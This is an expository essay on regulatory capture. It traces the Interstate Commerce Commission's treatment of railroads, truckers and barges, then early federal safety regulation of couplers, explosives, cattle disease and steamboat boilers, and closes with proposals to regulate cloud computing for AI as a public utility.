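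A rise in share prices isn't enough to establish capture, because it can't show that the railroads intended the result or worked for it. The documents on the short-haul rule of 1887 are mostly evidence against capture, since Reagan pressed for a firm rule over the objections of men who might have profited from it.

By 1910 railroad leaders favored a stricter short-haul rule, so some of them may have learned by then how much the rule benefited them. An economist who followed Stigler's advice and inferred the purpose of the 1887 rule from its effect on profits would credit the railroads with foresight they had not yet shown.

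## How the Commission came to protect carriers, 1920 to 1995

The case that railroads captured the Interstate Commerce Commission is stronger for the decades after 1920 than for its founding, which Kolko argued they had influenced. Before 1920, the Commission's main job was to stop railroads from charging too much. The Transportation Act of 1920 also made it responsible for seeing that they earned enough, and later laws gave it control over the trucks and barges that competed with them.

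### A commission responsible for railroad profits

The 1920 Act required the Commission to set rates at which the railroads as a whole would earn a fair return on the value of their property. Huntington (1952), in *The Marasmus of the ICC*, lists the powers that came with this duty. The Commission could set minimum rates, approve pools, and decide whether a railroad might build a new line or abandon an old one. It was also supposed to collect excess profits from strong railroads and use them to help weak ones. With these powers, the Commission could do much of what Albert Fink had wanted around 1880, and its control of construction also kept new lines out of a market.

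*The Cost of Railroad Regulation* (Federico and Sharp, 2012) puts the target return at about 5.5%. In 1920 the Commission raised interstate rates by a third, just as farm prices began to fall. The cost of shipping grain by rail from Chicago to New York rose from 6.7% of the grain's Chicago price in June 1920 to 22.5% in November 1921. The Commission then cut rates by 10% and kept them fairly steady for the rest of the decade.

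Federico and Sharp also tested whether shippers still benefited when railroads became more efficient. From 1889 to 1920, each 1% rise in railroad productivity was associated with a fall of about 1.2% in real freight rates. From 1921 to 1953, the fall was only about 0.5%. Their model is simple, but the difference between the periods is large. It doesn't prove that the railroads had captured the Commission, because the Commission was under instructions from Congress to look after railroad earnings until 1933.

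### Trucks under the Commission

In 1932 the Commission reported that hardly anyone wanted it to protect shippers from truckers' charges. The demand for regulation came mostly from railroads, which wanted minimum rates for trucks. The Commission endorsed regulation anyway, and railroad representatives helped draft the Motor Carrier Act of 1935. Farm organizations, most industrial shippers and, at first, most truckers opposed it, although a group of long-haul trucking firms supported it from the start.

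The law also had supporters who were not serving the railroads. Commissioner Joseph Eastman recommended it, though he was well known for wanting the government to own the railroads, as Revell notes in *Cooperation, Capture, and Autonomy* (2000).

The 1935 Act gave the Commission power over truckers' rates and over who could enter the business. A "grandfather clause" let firms stay if they were already operating on a set date, but according to Huntington, the Commission read the clause narrowly and rejected many of them. It often restricted those it accepted to certain goods, customers or territories.

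Minimum rates were meant to keep trucking stable, but they could also keep a cheaper competitor from charging less. Truckers themselves first asked the Commission to set minimum rates for trucking, and in 1940 it did so for Trunk Line territory, roughly the Middle Atlantic states. Suppose the minimum and the railroad's rate are both 50 cents per hundred pounds, and a trucker can carry the goods for 45. He must persuade the Commission to change its order before he can charge that rate. A railroad that wants to charge 45 cents can file the new rate, which takes effect unless the Commission suspends it. Eastman objected in a dissent that the order made it much harder for truckers than for railroads to lower their rates. Truckers petitioned for a remedy, which the Commission refused.

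From 1937 to 1940 the Commission also made truckers justify rate cuts that railroads could make without justification. In 1938 Congress gave truckers and railroads the same wording on the burden of proof, but the Commission kept treating them differently for two more years. Charles Morgan, an analyst at the Commission, defended this treatment in *The ICC Re-Examined*, a 1953 exchange with Huntington, by saying that the Commission had rejected truckers' cuts for lack of evidence that the new rates would cover their costs. That test would be reasonable if the Commission had applied it to everyone, but it let railroads cut their small-shipment rates, which already failed to cover costs.

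In 1950 the Commission blocked a merger that would have created a coast-to-coast trucking company. It said it had to preserve the "inherent advantages of rail transportation" for large transcontinental shipments. When the companies asked it to reconsider, it added that the merger would also have hurt other truckers.

### Barges and rate bureaus

Congress put inland barges under the Commission in 1940. The railroads and the Commission had pushed for this, while farm groups, shippers and most barge operators had fought it. The next year the Commission let railroads charge more to carry grain east from Chicago if the grain had arrived by barge. If a barge saves a grain merchant 4 cents and the railroad adds 4 cents to the rest of the trip, he has no reason to use the barge. In 1947 the Supreme Court overturned the Commission's approval of the higher charges.

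The railroads also wanted protection from antitrust law. They set many of their rates through rate bureaus, associations in which competing carriers agreed on what to charge. In 1932 the major western railroads signed an agreement for settling rate disputes among themselves. Members of the Commission knew about it for eleven years but never made the railroads file it. The Justice Department obtained a copy in April 1943, and the railroads canceled the agreement nine days later.

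The department then sued, and the Commission joined the railroads in asking Congress for an exemption. In 1948 Congress passed the Reed-Bulwinkle Act over President Truman's veto. The act let the Commission exempt such agreements from antitrust law by approving them. Morgan denied that the Commission was lenient, noting that of the first 29 agreements it decided, it had approved only 6 as submitted. But by his own figures it approved another 17 with conditions or changes, for a total of 23.

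### Huntington's diagnosis and Bernstein's life cycle

Huntington, then a young political scientist at Harvard, thought the Commission favored the railroads because it needed their political support. Agencies depend on such support to defend their budgets and powers. Until the First World War the Commission relied on farmers and shippers, but they lost interest once it had ended the worst abuses. In the 1920s it turned to the railroads. Huntington thought their support had sustained the Commission for a generation but was now destroying it, because trucks and airlines were growing and the railroads were not. He called this decline "marasmus," a medical term for wasting away.

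Huntington's best evidence of what the Commission gained comes from 1950, when President Truman proposed to give the chairmen of several regulatory commissions more administrative power. Railroad witnesses dominated the Senate hearings on the plan for the ICC, and the Senate rejected it by 66 to 13. Huntington says that five other commissions had to accept similar plans, but his footnote reports that the Senate also rejected the one for the Federal Communications Commission, which leaves four.

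Huntington compared freight rates with wholesale prices to show what the railroads got in return, setting both at 100 in 1913. By 1945 freight rates had reached 173.8 and wholesale prices only 151.6. He called the gap the price of railroad support. Morgan objected that changes in the kinds of goods shipped distorted the freight index, and Huntington conceded the point. The comparison is also weak because prices collapsed in the Depression, which would have produced a similar gap even if the Commission had done nothing.

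The years of rising prices are better evidence. Before 1918 the Commission mostly refused to let rates keep up with inflation. Between June 1946 and September 1951 it approved ten general rate increases totaling 67.6%.

Marver Bernstein turned this history into a general theory in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He thought regulatory commissions went through a life cycle. Public anger produces a law, and an inexperienced but zealous young commission takes on the industry. Then the public loses interest, and the commission gradually adopts the industry's outlook. In old age it mainly defends the existing order. In a passage that Revell quotes, Bernstein wrote that the ICC had lost its vitality and independence by the 1920s.

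Huntington's theory fits the ICC better than Bernstein's. Bernstein expected an aging commission to grow passive, but the ICC spent the 1930s and 1940s campaigning for power over trucks and barges and for the antitrust exemption. If Huntington was right, a commission could also recover by finding new supporters.

### Independent commissioners, failing railroads and protected truckers

Revell argues that the Commission's procedures and precedents gave it considerable independence in the 1920s. He disputes historians' view that Progressive commissioners made railroads share their terminals until Republican appointees ended this. The Commission refused to make the Pennsylvania Railroad open its York terminal to a competitor in 1922, when Progressives were still influential. In 1928, after Progressives had supposedly lost their influence, it made another railroad keep sharing twelve miles of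 its main line. These cases count against a simple political explanation. They are less of a problem for Huntington, because they largely concerned how railroads should divide traffic among themselves, and a commission that favored railroads could have ruled either way.

The railroads' finances are harder to reconcile with regulatory capture. Federico and Sharp find that returns rose in the 1920s but peaked at 5.23% in 1929, just short of the target. In the 1930s, returns ranged from about 0.1% to 1.2%. By 1970 several large railroads in the Northeast were facing bankruptcy, and Congress later combined them into Conrail under federal control.

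The railroads could have captured the Commission and still declined, as Huntington thought was happening, but some of its rules hurt them. They needed its permission to abandon a line that lost money. After 1940 it also kept the rates of railroads, trucks and barges in roughly constant proportion, a policy known as umbrella ratemaking. A commission that served only the railroads would hardly have insisted on this policy, because a railroad that cut its costs could not easily use the savings to win traffic from trucks.

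Truckers gained from the same policy. Morgan pointed out that they had profited by "following the rails up" after each general increase in railroad rates. They complained constantly that the Commission favored the railroads, and after the war they considered campaigning to escape its control. But they eventually asked for a separate commission, which suggests that they valued regulation and mainly disliked the Commission. By 1980 the American Trucking Associations and the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, were fighting to keep regulation.

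Railroad workers who kept their jobs did well too. Their average real pay was a third higher in 1940 than in 1929, although the railroads had cut about 40% of their workforce by 1933. It is unclear how much of this gain they owed to the Commission, since they also had strong unions.

From the mid-1930s to about 1950, the railroads captured part of the Commission's work, mainly through its powers to set minimum truck rates, control entry into trucking, and approve rate bureaus. This nearly meets Carpenter and Moss's test, because Congress had asked for "fair and impartial regulation" of every kind of transport, but the Commission repeatedly favored the railroads, which had lobbied for the powers it used. The case for capture is weaker in the 1920s because Congress had told the Commission to protect railroad earnings. After about 1950, established truckers increasingly shared the protection,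 so the Commission is better described as shielding carriers in general from competition.

### What regulation cost

Federico and Sharp estimate that regulation between the wars cost farmers and consumers between 0.55% and 3.1% of national income a year. They call these figures very crude. For the upper figure, they assume that regulation raised freight costs by 10% of the price of the goods, that producers and buyers each paid half, and that the goods shipped were worth 30% of national income. Each side then loses 5% of 30%, or 1.5% of national income, for a total of 3%. The remaining 0.1% comes from trade that higher freight costs prevented. Almost all of the estimate is therefore money that passed from farmers and consumers to the railroads, rather than lost output.

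*The Costs of Price Regulation* estimates a much lower cost for railroad regulation, about $90 million a year, based on how prices and traffic changed after deregulation. Earlier studies assumed that railroads would lower their rates and win back traffic from other kinds of transport, but the article finds that they did neither. However, a calculation based on prices and market shares can leave out another cost of regulation, the money railroads wasted on track and workers they did not need.

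### The Staggers Act and the end of the Commission

The Staggers Act of 1980 gave railroads much more freedom to set their own rates, sign private contracts with shippers and abandon unprofitable lines. It kept a safeguard for shippers with no alternative. If a haul adds $1,000 to a railroad's costs and no other railroad, truck or barge can do the job, the shipper can challenge a rate above $1,800.

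A Cato Institute article on the Act's first thirty years, by consultants who had studied railroad competition for the government, reports these changes:

| | 1980 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Large railroads | 39 | 7 in 2000 |
| Revenue share of the four largest | 35% | About 90% in 2000 |
| Freight rates after inflation (1980 = 100) | 100 | About 60 in 2008 |
| Miles of line owned by large railroads (1980 = 100) | 100 | 57 in 2008 |

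Railroad productivity grew 3.7% a year from 1980 to 2008, about three and a half times as fast as in private business generally. The Act was only part of the cause, because growing demand for western coal and Asian imports also filled trains over long distances. Shippers received all of the gains through lower rates until 2000, after which about 90% went to the railroads.

Buck thinks most accounts of deregulation pay too little attention to these later years. Two railroads now dominate the West and two others the East, and rates rose almost 30% faster than inflation between 2005 and 2022. His comparison starts near the low point for rates, so the rise does not cancel the earlier fall. His evidence on service is more troubling. Railroads have cut about a quarter of their workers since 2015. In 2021 Union Pacific, which had closed a large yard near Chicago two years before, stopped carrying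 containers from Los Angeles to Chicago for a week because it could not handle the volume. Buck also reports that accident rates at Norfolk Southern have more than doubled since 2013.

Congress also deregulated trucking in 1980, and the Commission, under its chairman, Darius Gaskins, willingly interpreted the new law as removing most of its control over truckers. The ICC Termination Act of 1995 abolished the Commission and gave its remaining powers over railroads to a new Surface Transportation Board. Railroads remained common carriers, though with weaker duties than before.

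## Railroad safety rules: couplers, explosives and cattle disease

In the 1890s, the Interstate Commerce Commission was losing its power over rates while enforcing a safety law against the same railroads. If the railroads could weaken every rule that governed them, the safety rules should have been no stronger than the rate rules.

### The coupler law of 1893

For most of the nineteenth century, a brakeman stood between two freight cars as they met and joined them with an iron link and pin. To slow the train, he climbed along the tops of the moving cars and turned the hand brakes. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, reports that in 1893 one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died at work. Coupling accounted for 44% of the casualties, and makers of artificial limbs advertised to railroad workers.

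Railroads generally opposed safety laws because of their cost. But conflicting state laws led part of the industry to ask for a single federal standard, as some executives had done with rates. According to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, automatic couplers and air brakes made railroads more productive as well as safer, and the companies began installing them after 1888.

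In March 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, formally *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*. From January 1, 1898, every car in interstate traffic had to have couplers that locked on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. Every train had to have enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed without help from brakemen. Each violation carried a $100 penalty. The Act also stopped railroads from arguing in court that a worker hurt by an illegal car had accepted the risk by staying in his job.

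The coupler rule specified a result and left the design to the railroads. Congress let the railroads' trade association, the American Railway Association, choose the standard height for the bars that held the couplers. If it had failed to, the Commission would have had to choose.

The Commission could extend the deadlines after a hearing, and the railroads asked it to. It first gave them until January 1900. The Monthly Catalog's *Application of railroad companies for further extension of time* records a second order, of December 1899, which gave them another seven months. The coupler rule therefore took full effect two years and seven months late. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) treats the long wait as proof of industry's overwhelming power. The casualty figures that McDonald reprints from a trade journal suggest a more mixed verdict:

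| Year | Trainmen employed | Killed in coupling | Injured in coupling | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 49 |
| 1895 | 157,731 | 189 | 6,077 | 39 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 4,698 | 29 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 180 | 5,055 | 28 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 2,377 | 11 |
| 1904 | 253,834 | 269 | 3,506 | 14 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 11 |

The injury rate fell 42% between 1893 and 1899, while the railroads were still converting their cars. Some of that fall probably came from the depression that began in 1893, since accidents tend to rise when railroads are busy and have many new workers. The rate fell another 60% in the two years around the final deadline, even though the railroads were hiring again, so this second fall is better evidence that the law reduced injuries.

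A deadline for all railroads also brought the full benefit of automatic couplers sooner than voluntary adoption could have. Railroads constantly exchanged cars, and an automatic coupler fully protected a brakeman only if the other car had one too. A railroad that converted its cars early therefore got only part of the benefit until the others did the same. If half of all cars have automatic couplers and trains mix them at random, only a quarter of couplings involve two such cars. At 90%, the share is 81%.

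The delay was harmful for the same reason. If railroads had reached the 1901 injury rate by the original deadline, about 3,000 fewer trainmen would have been hurt in 1899 alone. But Congress had allowed extensions for good cause, and the depression had left many railroads short of money. At worst, the delay was weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because industry influence reduced the law's benefits without canceling them.

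### How much credit the law deserves

British figures provide a rough check on the American ones. Aldrich reports that in 1889 coupling killed 1.73 of every thousand American trainmen and 0.94 of every thousand British ones. By 1901 the rates were almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.74. American deaths from braking also fell, from 3.25 per thousand to 2.03. But American trainmen's death rate from all causes rose from 6.45 per thousand in 1895 to 7.35 in 1901, so trainmen were still dying in accidents that the law did not address.

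Aldrich calls the campaign for better brakes and couplers the most successful effort to improve work safety in that century. He gives the law only part of the credit, since railroads had already begun to convert and the Commission's first accident statistics had added to the pressure. He thinks the many narrower safety rules that followed had little effect, even together. He thinks a 1908 law that made it easier for injured railroad workers to sue did more, because it raised the cost of a worker's death from perhaps $200 to $2,000.

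The 1893 Act did not provide for inspectors. It only required the Commission to notify federal prosecutors of any violations it learned about. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones Safety* dates the Commission's separate safety division to 1911 and a larger role for its inspectors to 1917. McDonald describes the Commission's approach as cooperative from the start, which could have made it easy for railroads to weaken the law.

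Instead, the law became stricter. In 1903 Congress closed a loophole for cars that railroads said they were using only within one state. It also required power brakes on half the cars in each train and let the Commission raise that share. The Commission raised it to 75% in 1905 and 85% in 1910. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could not escape liability by showing that it had taken reasonable care of its equipment.

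The coupler law's wording probably helped, because Congress had written the standard and the deadline into the statute. The 1887 Act, by contrast, contained no clear grant of power over rates, as the Court had found in 1897. Anyone could also tell what kind of coupler a freight car had by looking at it, whereas deciding whether a rate was reasonable took a long argument about costs.

### Explosives and the railroads' own inspectors

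Railroads asked for federal rules on explosives. Aldrich (2002), in *Regulating Transportation of Hazardous Substances*, traces these rules to the Pennsylvania Railroad, whose lawyer had drafted the 1903 law against rebates. The company had its own rules for shipping explosives, but they were hard to enforce, and strict rules could drive customers to a competitor. It therefore wanted the same rules to apply to every railroad.

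James McCrea of the Pennsylvania Railroad helped prepare a bill that reached Congress in 1904. The next year a train hit dynamite at Harrisburg, and the New York Times reported 20 dead and 100 hurt. The American Railway Association then adopted voluntary rules and set up a Bureau of Explosives to inspect shipments. President Theodore Roosevelt took part in the decision to lend it an army ordnance officer, B. W. Dunn.

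Under a law Congress passed in 1908, the Interstate Commerce Commission supplied the legal authority, while the railroads' bureau took the lead in drafting the rules and inspecting shipments. Congress did not formally approve this delegation until 1921.

The railroads helped write the explosives law, drafted the rules under it and employed the inspectors, but this may not be regulatory capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. Their definition also requires a shift away from the public interest, and on explosives the railroads wanted much the same thing as the public, because an explosion could destroy their trains and track as well as kill bystanders. The bureau ran a chemical laboratory, tested how explosives reacted to impact and worked on better packaging, including waterproof wrappers for dynamite.

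Most of the work under the voluntary rules of 1905 also fell on shippers, which Aldrich thinks is partly why the rules met no opposition. The railroads showed that they could police their customers, which is easier than policing themselves. Explosives manufacturers formed their own institute in 1913, partly to deal with the bureau.

The bureau's results are hard to measure. Explosives caused only 132 of the more than 120,000 railroad deaths and injuries in 1907, and the Commission never published figures on explosions. McDonald credits the rules on hazardous cargo with a reduction of more than 78% over fifteen years, but does not say what was reduced.

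The Bureau of Explosives at least outlasted most of the industry's earlier attempts at self-regulation. Schwantes writes in *Knowledge Generation, Managerial Reform, and Self-Regulation in the Nineteenth-Century American Railroad Industry* that most voluntary associations for technical and operating standards published reports and then faded away without achieving real reform. Legal backing probably helped the bureau avoid the same fate.

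### Federal agents in the cattle cars

In the 1890s, the Bureau of Animal Industry probably interfered with railroads more than the Interstate Commerce Commission did. Congress founded the Bureau within the Department of Agriculture in 1884 to fight contagious livestock diseases. *The Origins of Economic Regulation in the United States* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2019) argues that the Bureau was far more powerful than the Commission and that historians have largely forgotten it.

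Railroads and river shippers opposed the bill, and Chicago's meatpackers and stockyards led a campaign to defeat it. Texans in Congress also opposed it, including John Reagan, who was promoting his own railroad bill at the time. He thought that federal agents had no right to act inside a state. The law that passed limited the bureau to 24 staff and gave it no power to quarantine a state.

Congress strengthened the bureau after an outbreak of contagious pleuropneumonia, a cattle disease, in Chicago. In September 1886 veterinarians found the disease near the center of the city and traced it to distillery sheds that housed thousands of cattle. Dairymen had been butchering sick cows and selling the meat. Illinois's governor, Richard Oglesby, would not let federal agents take charge.

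In early 1887 Congress provided $500,000 to buy and destroy cattle exposed to the disease, hire as many people as necessary and enforce quarantines. Norman Colman, the commissioner of agriculture, then threatened to quarantine all of Illinois. Governor Oglesby gave in, and in May Colman shut down the cattle trade in Cook County. The governors of 34 states and territories accepted his rules. Federal agents could now enter farms, kill suspect animals, order owners to disinfect their property and stop rail shipments. They found the last infected animal in March 1892, after about five years and $1.5 million of federal spending.

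Railroads faced even more supervision over Texas fever, a disease that ticks spread from southern cattle to northern ones. From 1889 they had to carry southern cattle in separate cars, keep them in separate pens and clean the infected cars. In 1893 inspectors examined 64,184 carloads of southern cattle and supervised the disinfection of 56,406 cars. Railroads sometimes tried to avoid the inspections or deceive the inspectors.

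### Why the cattle bureau was hard to capture

Olmstead and Rhode find little evidence that any industry captured the bureau before the Second World War. They think the bureau often influenced industry instead, as business leaders came to see that federal rules made their herds more productive and their products easier to sell.

The bureau's task made favoritism difficult to hide, because inspectors could count infected cattle and the disease would have kept spreading if they had gone easy on a favored packer. The inspectors also examined the animals in person, while the Interstate Commerce Commission could do much of its work in an office, comparing published rates with invoices and hearing complaints.

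The bureau's scientists helped it in court. In 1878 the Supreme Court had struck down a Missouri ban on Texas cattle because the state could not show which animals were dangerous. In 1889 it upheld an Iowa law on damage caused by Texas cattle and cited the bureau's reports. In 1902 the Court ruled that a shipper broke the federal law only if he knew his animals were infected. Congress then changed the law, and from 1905 prosecutors only had to show that he had moved the animals across a posted quarantine line.

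Exporters in the industry had a reason to want strict inspection. Livestock and animal products made up about 20% of American merchandise exports in the late 1870s, and in 1879 European governments began to restrict them for fear of disease. Supporters of the bureau hoped its certificates would reopen those markets, but foreign governments would not have trusted certificates from a lax inspector.

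The bureau also gained supporters as it succeeded. Once it had cleared a district of disease, farmers there wanted it to keep infected cattle out, and their representatives in Congress often went from opposing the bureau to supporting it. If Huntington was right, the Interstate Commerce Commission had instead lost the support of farmers and shippers because it succeeded.

Olmstead and Rhode clearly admire the bureau, but some of its rules favored one part of the industry over another. Restrictions on southern cattle hurt Texas ranchers and helped northern owners of improved breeds. Economists who follow Gary Libecap's work argue that the bureau's federal meat inspection, which began in 1891, was unnecessary and mostly redistributed income. Olmstead and Rhode answer that the big packers were often grossly negligent.

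The bureau was independent of industry, but it was heavy-handed and careless about the limits of its authority. The government began restricting Texas cattle in 1889, although the 1884 law had largely exempted Texas fever. Between 1919 and 1940, a campaign against cattle tuberculosis destroyed nearly four million animals, and veterinarians entered farms with or without permission. Iowa imposed martial law to put down riots. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that the benefits of many of the bureau's campaigns were at least ten times the costs.

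### Steamboat boilers and the choice of cases

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after a series of boiler explosions. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 article in the Washington University Law Review, explains why it failed. The law required inspectors to ensure boilers were safe but did not define "safe". Local judges chose the inspectors and could not appoint anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats, which ruled out many people who understood the boats.

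In 1852 Congress specified materials for steamboat boilers, required a pressure test and made engineers and pilots obtain licenses. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, compared explosions on western rivers with the distance that passengers and crew traveled. They found an average of about 8 explosions per billion person-miles in the five years to 1852 and about 2 in the next five. The rate had also fallen by more than half after the first law, in 1838, but they attribute a dramatic effect only to the 1852 law, because travel had been getting safer all along. They suggest that federal research on boilers may have done more than either law.

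Local officials still enforced the 1852 law unevenly. In 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overloaded and running on a poorly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress created a central inspection service in 1871.

Anyone arguing that safety regulation resists capture can choose cases that turned out well. The steamboat law of 1838 is one failure to weigh against the successes, but it failed mainly because Congress wrote it badly. A more serious problem is that in the three main cases, someone powerful in the industry stood to gain from strict rules. Automatic couplers made railroads more productive, the explosives rules protected railroad property, and inspection helped meat exporters sell abroad. These cases are therefore weaker evidence about rules that would only cost an industry money.

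The Hours of Service Act of 1907 is closer to such a rule. Congress passed it over the railroads' objections to its cost, but it still let train crews work for 16 hours at a stretch. In 1903 the Interstate Commerce Commission asked for a law requiring block signals, which keep two trains off the same stretch of track, and in 1912 its expert board recommended making them compulsory under specified conditions. Congress did not give the Commission general power to require them until 1937.

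## The case for treating cloud compute as a public utility

Proposals to make cloud computing a public utility borrow more from the railroad laws on discrimination than from those on safety. A public utility is a company that supplies an essential service, such as electricity, under public rules about whom it must serve and on what terms. Supporters see an AI start-up that rents chips from Google much as reformers in 1906 saw an independent coal mine that had to ship its coal on a railroad that also owned mines.

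### Supplier, investor and competitor

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) makes the fullest legal argument for such rules. It divides AI into layers of chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell models and applications as well as cloud computing, so each can use its cloud to favor its own products, for example by charging rival developers more, giving them worse service or copying their best ideas. Investors who expect this avoid start-ups that would compete with the three companies. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore think regulation would increase innovation, as they believe similar rules for internet transmission did for online services. They think free, downloadable models don't solve the problem because developers still need access to chips to run them.

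Supporters of utility regulation also doubt that antitrust law is enough. Enforcers bring one case at a time, usually after the harm is done, and American courts are reluctant to make a company deal with its rivals. Britain's experience gives them some support. In 2024 its competition authority opened merger inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and it had closed both by January 2025. A utility rule would apply to a cloud company whether or not a particular deal counted as a merger.

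Two works from 2025 turn this argument into policy proposals. The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* calls for a dedicated regulator that would audit and stress-test cloud companies and guarantee access on fair terms. Ramzanali's policy paper includes a model bill. Ramzanali cites both of the other works heavily and thanks Sitaraman for comments, so the three are not independent.

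### What the companies' own documents show

The best evidence for the alleged harm comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships. Its staff described the results in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which lists these publicly reported amounts:

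| Partnership | Investment in the AI lab | Cloud spending the lab promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The investors therefore got much of their money back as sales revenue. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner failed.

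The partnerships also gave the cloud companies information about firms they competed with. At least one cloud company could see its partner's customer counts and revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Another agreement effectively prevented a lab from releasing a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud.

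The evidence on rationing is thinner. One cloud company wrote that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" who received steep discounts, and that customers were hoarding GPUs. (GPUs are the chips most developers use to train AI.) In 2023 a cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups, which needed chips in short bursts and couldn't sign long contracts.

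Ramzanali cites the study as finding that a hyperscaler gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips to serve a large AI partner. The FTC staff wrote more cautiously that the partnerships' needs may at times have left too little capacity for others, and said they did not know whether supply for start-ups had since improved. A company that prefers long contracts might have turned the same start-ups away even if it had owned no stake in any AI lab.

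Two of the five commissioners objected to the part of the study that contains this evidence. Ferguson voted to publish the study, but in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) he told readers to skip its section on future risks or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He thought a quick study of five companies could not support broad conclusions, and that AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the big technology companies. His criticism is fair when applied to the staff's speculation about competition, which they admitted they had not analyzed, but it doesn't make the internal documents in that section less informative.

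Events have weakened the claim that labs are locked in. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, but by September 2025 Ramzanali listed OpenAI among the customers of CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that specializes in AI. OpenAI was also an investor in Stargate, a joint venture to build data centers exclusively for OpenAI. A lab as large as OpenAI can evidently find other suppliers, but the start-ups in the FTC's documents had much less bargaining power.

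### Separating the cloud from the models

Structural separation is the most drastic remedy, and its supporters trace it to the commodities clause of the Hepburn Act of 1906. Narechania and Sitaraman describe the clause as covering any company in which a railroad had a stake, but the Supreme Court read it narrowly, which let several railroads keep their mines.

Ramzanali's bill is written more tightly. A cloud company could not own or control a business that sells or uses AI models, AI applications or finished software, except for AI that only improves its own operations. It also could not hold a "beneficial interest" in such a business, which the bill defines as access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. The partnerships in the FTC study would probably violate this rule. But a cloud company with a small stake in an AI lab, no inside information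 and no influence could apparently keep the stake, and would still profit if its cloud favored that lab.

The bill would require Amazon to part with its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), within twelve months. AWS could not share directors or staff with the company that kept the online store and the Alexa voice assistant. It could keep designing its own AI chips, because the bill separates the cloud from the layers above it but not from the chips below. AWS earns about 60% of Amazon's operating income, but Ramzanali argues that shareholders might still gain from the breakup, partly because some companies hesitate to buy cloud services from a competitor.

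The bill applies to companies of any size, so it would also break up companies that compete with the big three. Oracle, for example, would have to choose between its cloud and its large business in finished software. The Open Markets Institute would require only the dominant companies to sell their cloud businesses, which seems better suited to the problem.

Labs would lose a source of money too. The FTC found that cloud companies were by far the largest suppliers of capital and compute to OpenAI and Anthropic. Under Ramzanali's bill, Microsoft could have sold OpenAI computing time but could not have invested on the terms it did.

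A cloud company separated from its AI lab would lose its reason to favor that lab, but it would still have reason to favor big customers. An independent AWS could still give most of its chips to whoever signed the largest contract. The hoarding complaint in the FTC's documents was about large customers with steep discounts, so it supports an equal-treatment rule more directly than it supports a breakup.

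### Equal treatment and posted prices

Narechania and Sitaraman regard neutrality as a useful addition to separation but a second-best substitute for it. A neutrality rule lets a company own both a cloud and a lab but requires it to treat the lab like any other customer. A regulator can easily see whether Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI, but would find it much harder to tell whether Azure, Microsoft's cloud, answers OpenAI's requests faster than a rival lab's. The rival may also be afraid to complain about a supplier it depends on.

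Ramzanali's bill would prohibit cloud companies from discriminating in access, price or quality among similarly situated customers, including their own affiliates. A company could not favor an affiliate when capacity ran short, and it would have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service and setting priorities.

Suppose that during a shortage a cloud company has 10,000 chips free, a large lab asks for all of them, and ten start-ups ask for 500 each. Requests total 15,000. If everyone gets the same share of what they asked for, the lab receives about 6,667 chips and each start-up about 333. The start-ups get something, but the lab can get more by exaggerating its needs. The company could instead raise the posted price until requests fell to 10,000 chips, and the start-ups might be the first to drop out. The bill does not specify which method to use, and both could count as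 neutral.

Posted prices would help a medium-sized developer that now has to bargain without knowing what anyone else pays. The FTC found that some discounts for partners were much larger than certain advertised ones, but it could not compare the partner discounts with other customers' private discounts.

None of these proposals puts price-setting first. Narechania and Sitaraman note that regulators have sometimes added it to equal-access rules, and Ramzanali's bill leaves it out. An independent AWS could therefore comply by charging everyone the same high price. The proposals rely on competition to prevent that, so they also try to make it easier for customers to leave.

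Ramzanali's bill would not create a new commission either. The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general would enforce it, and injured customers could sue for three times their losses. The industry would have no single regulator to win over, but judges would decide many of the technical disputes. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes starting with the state commissions that oversee electricity companies. Since a data center in Virginia can serve a customer in Texas, these commissions could face the problem Illinois had in *Wabash*, when it tried to regulate rail journeys that crossed its border.

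### Moving between clouds

Portability rules let customers take their data to another provider, and interoperability rules require providers' systems to work together. Ramzanali's bill would impose both and ban egress fees. He imagines a life-science company that stores its data with AWS, analyzes its business on Azure, trains a genetics model on CoreWeave's cheaper chips and runs the finished model on Google's cloud. Today, it would pay to move its data and might have to rewrite its software at each step.

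Such a law could end the fees at once but would do less to reduce the rewriting. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. AI developers also write software for particular chips. AWS's tools for programming its Trainium chips work only with AWS chips, and customers can use Trainium only through AWS. If Anthropic wanted to move a model from Trainium to Google's chips, it would still have to rewrite some of its software, even if transferring the data were free.

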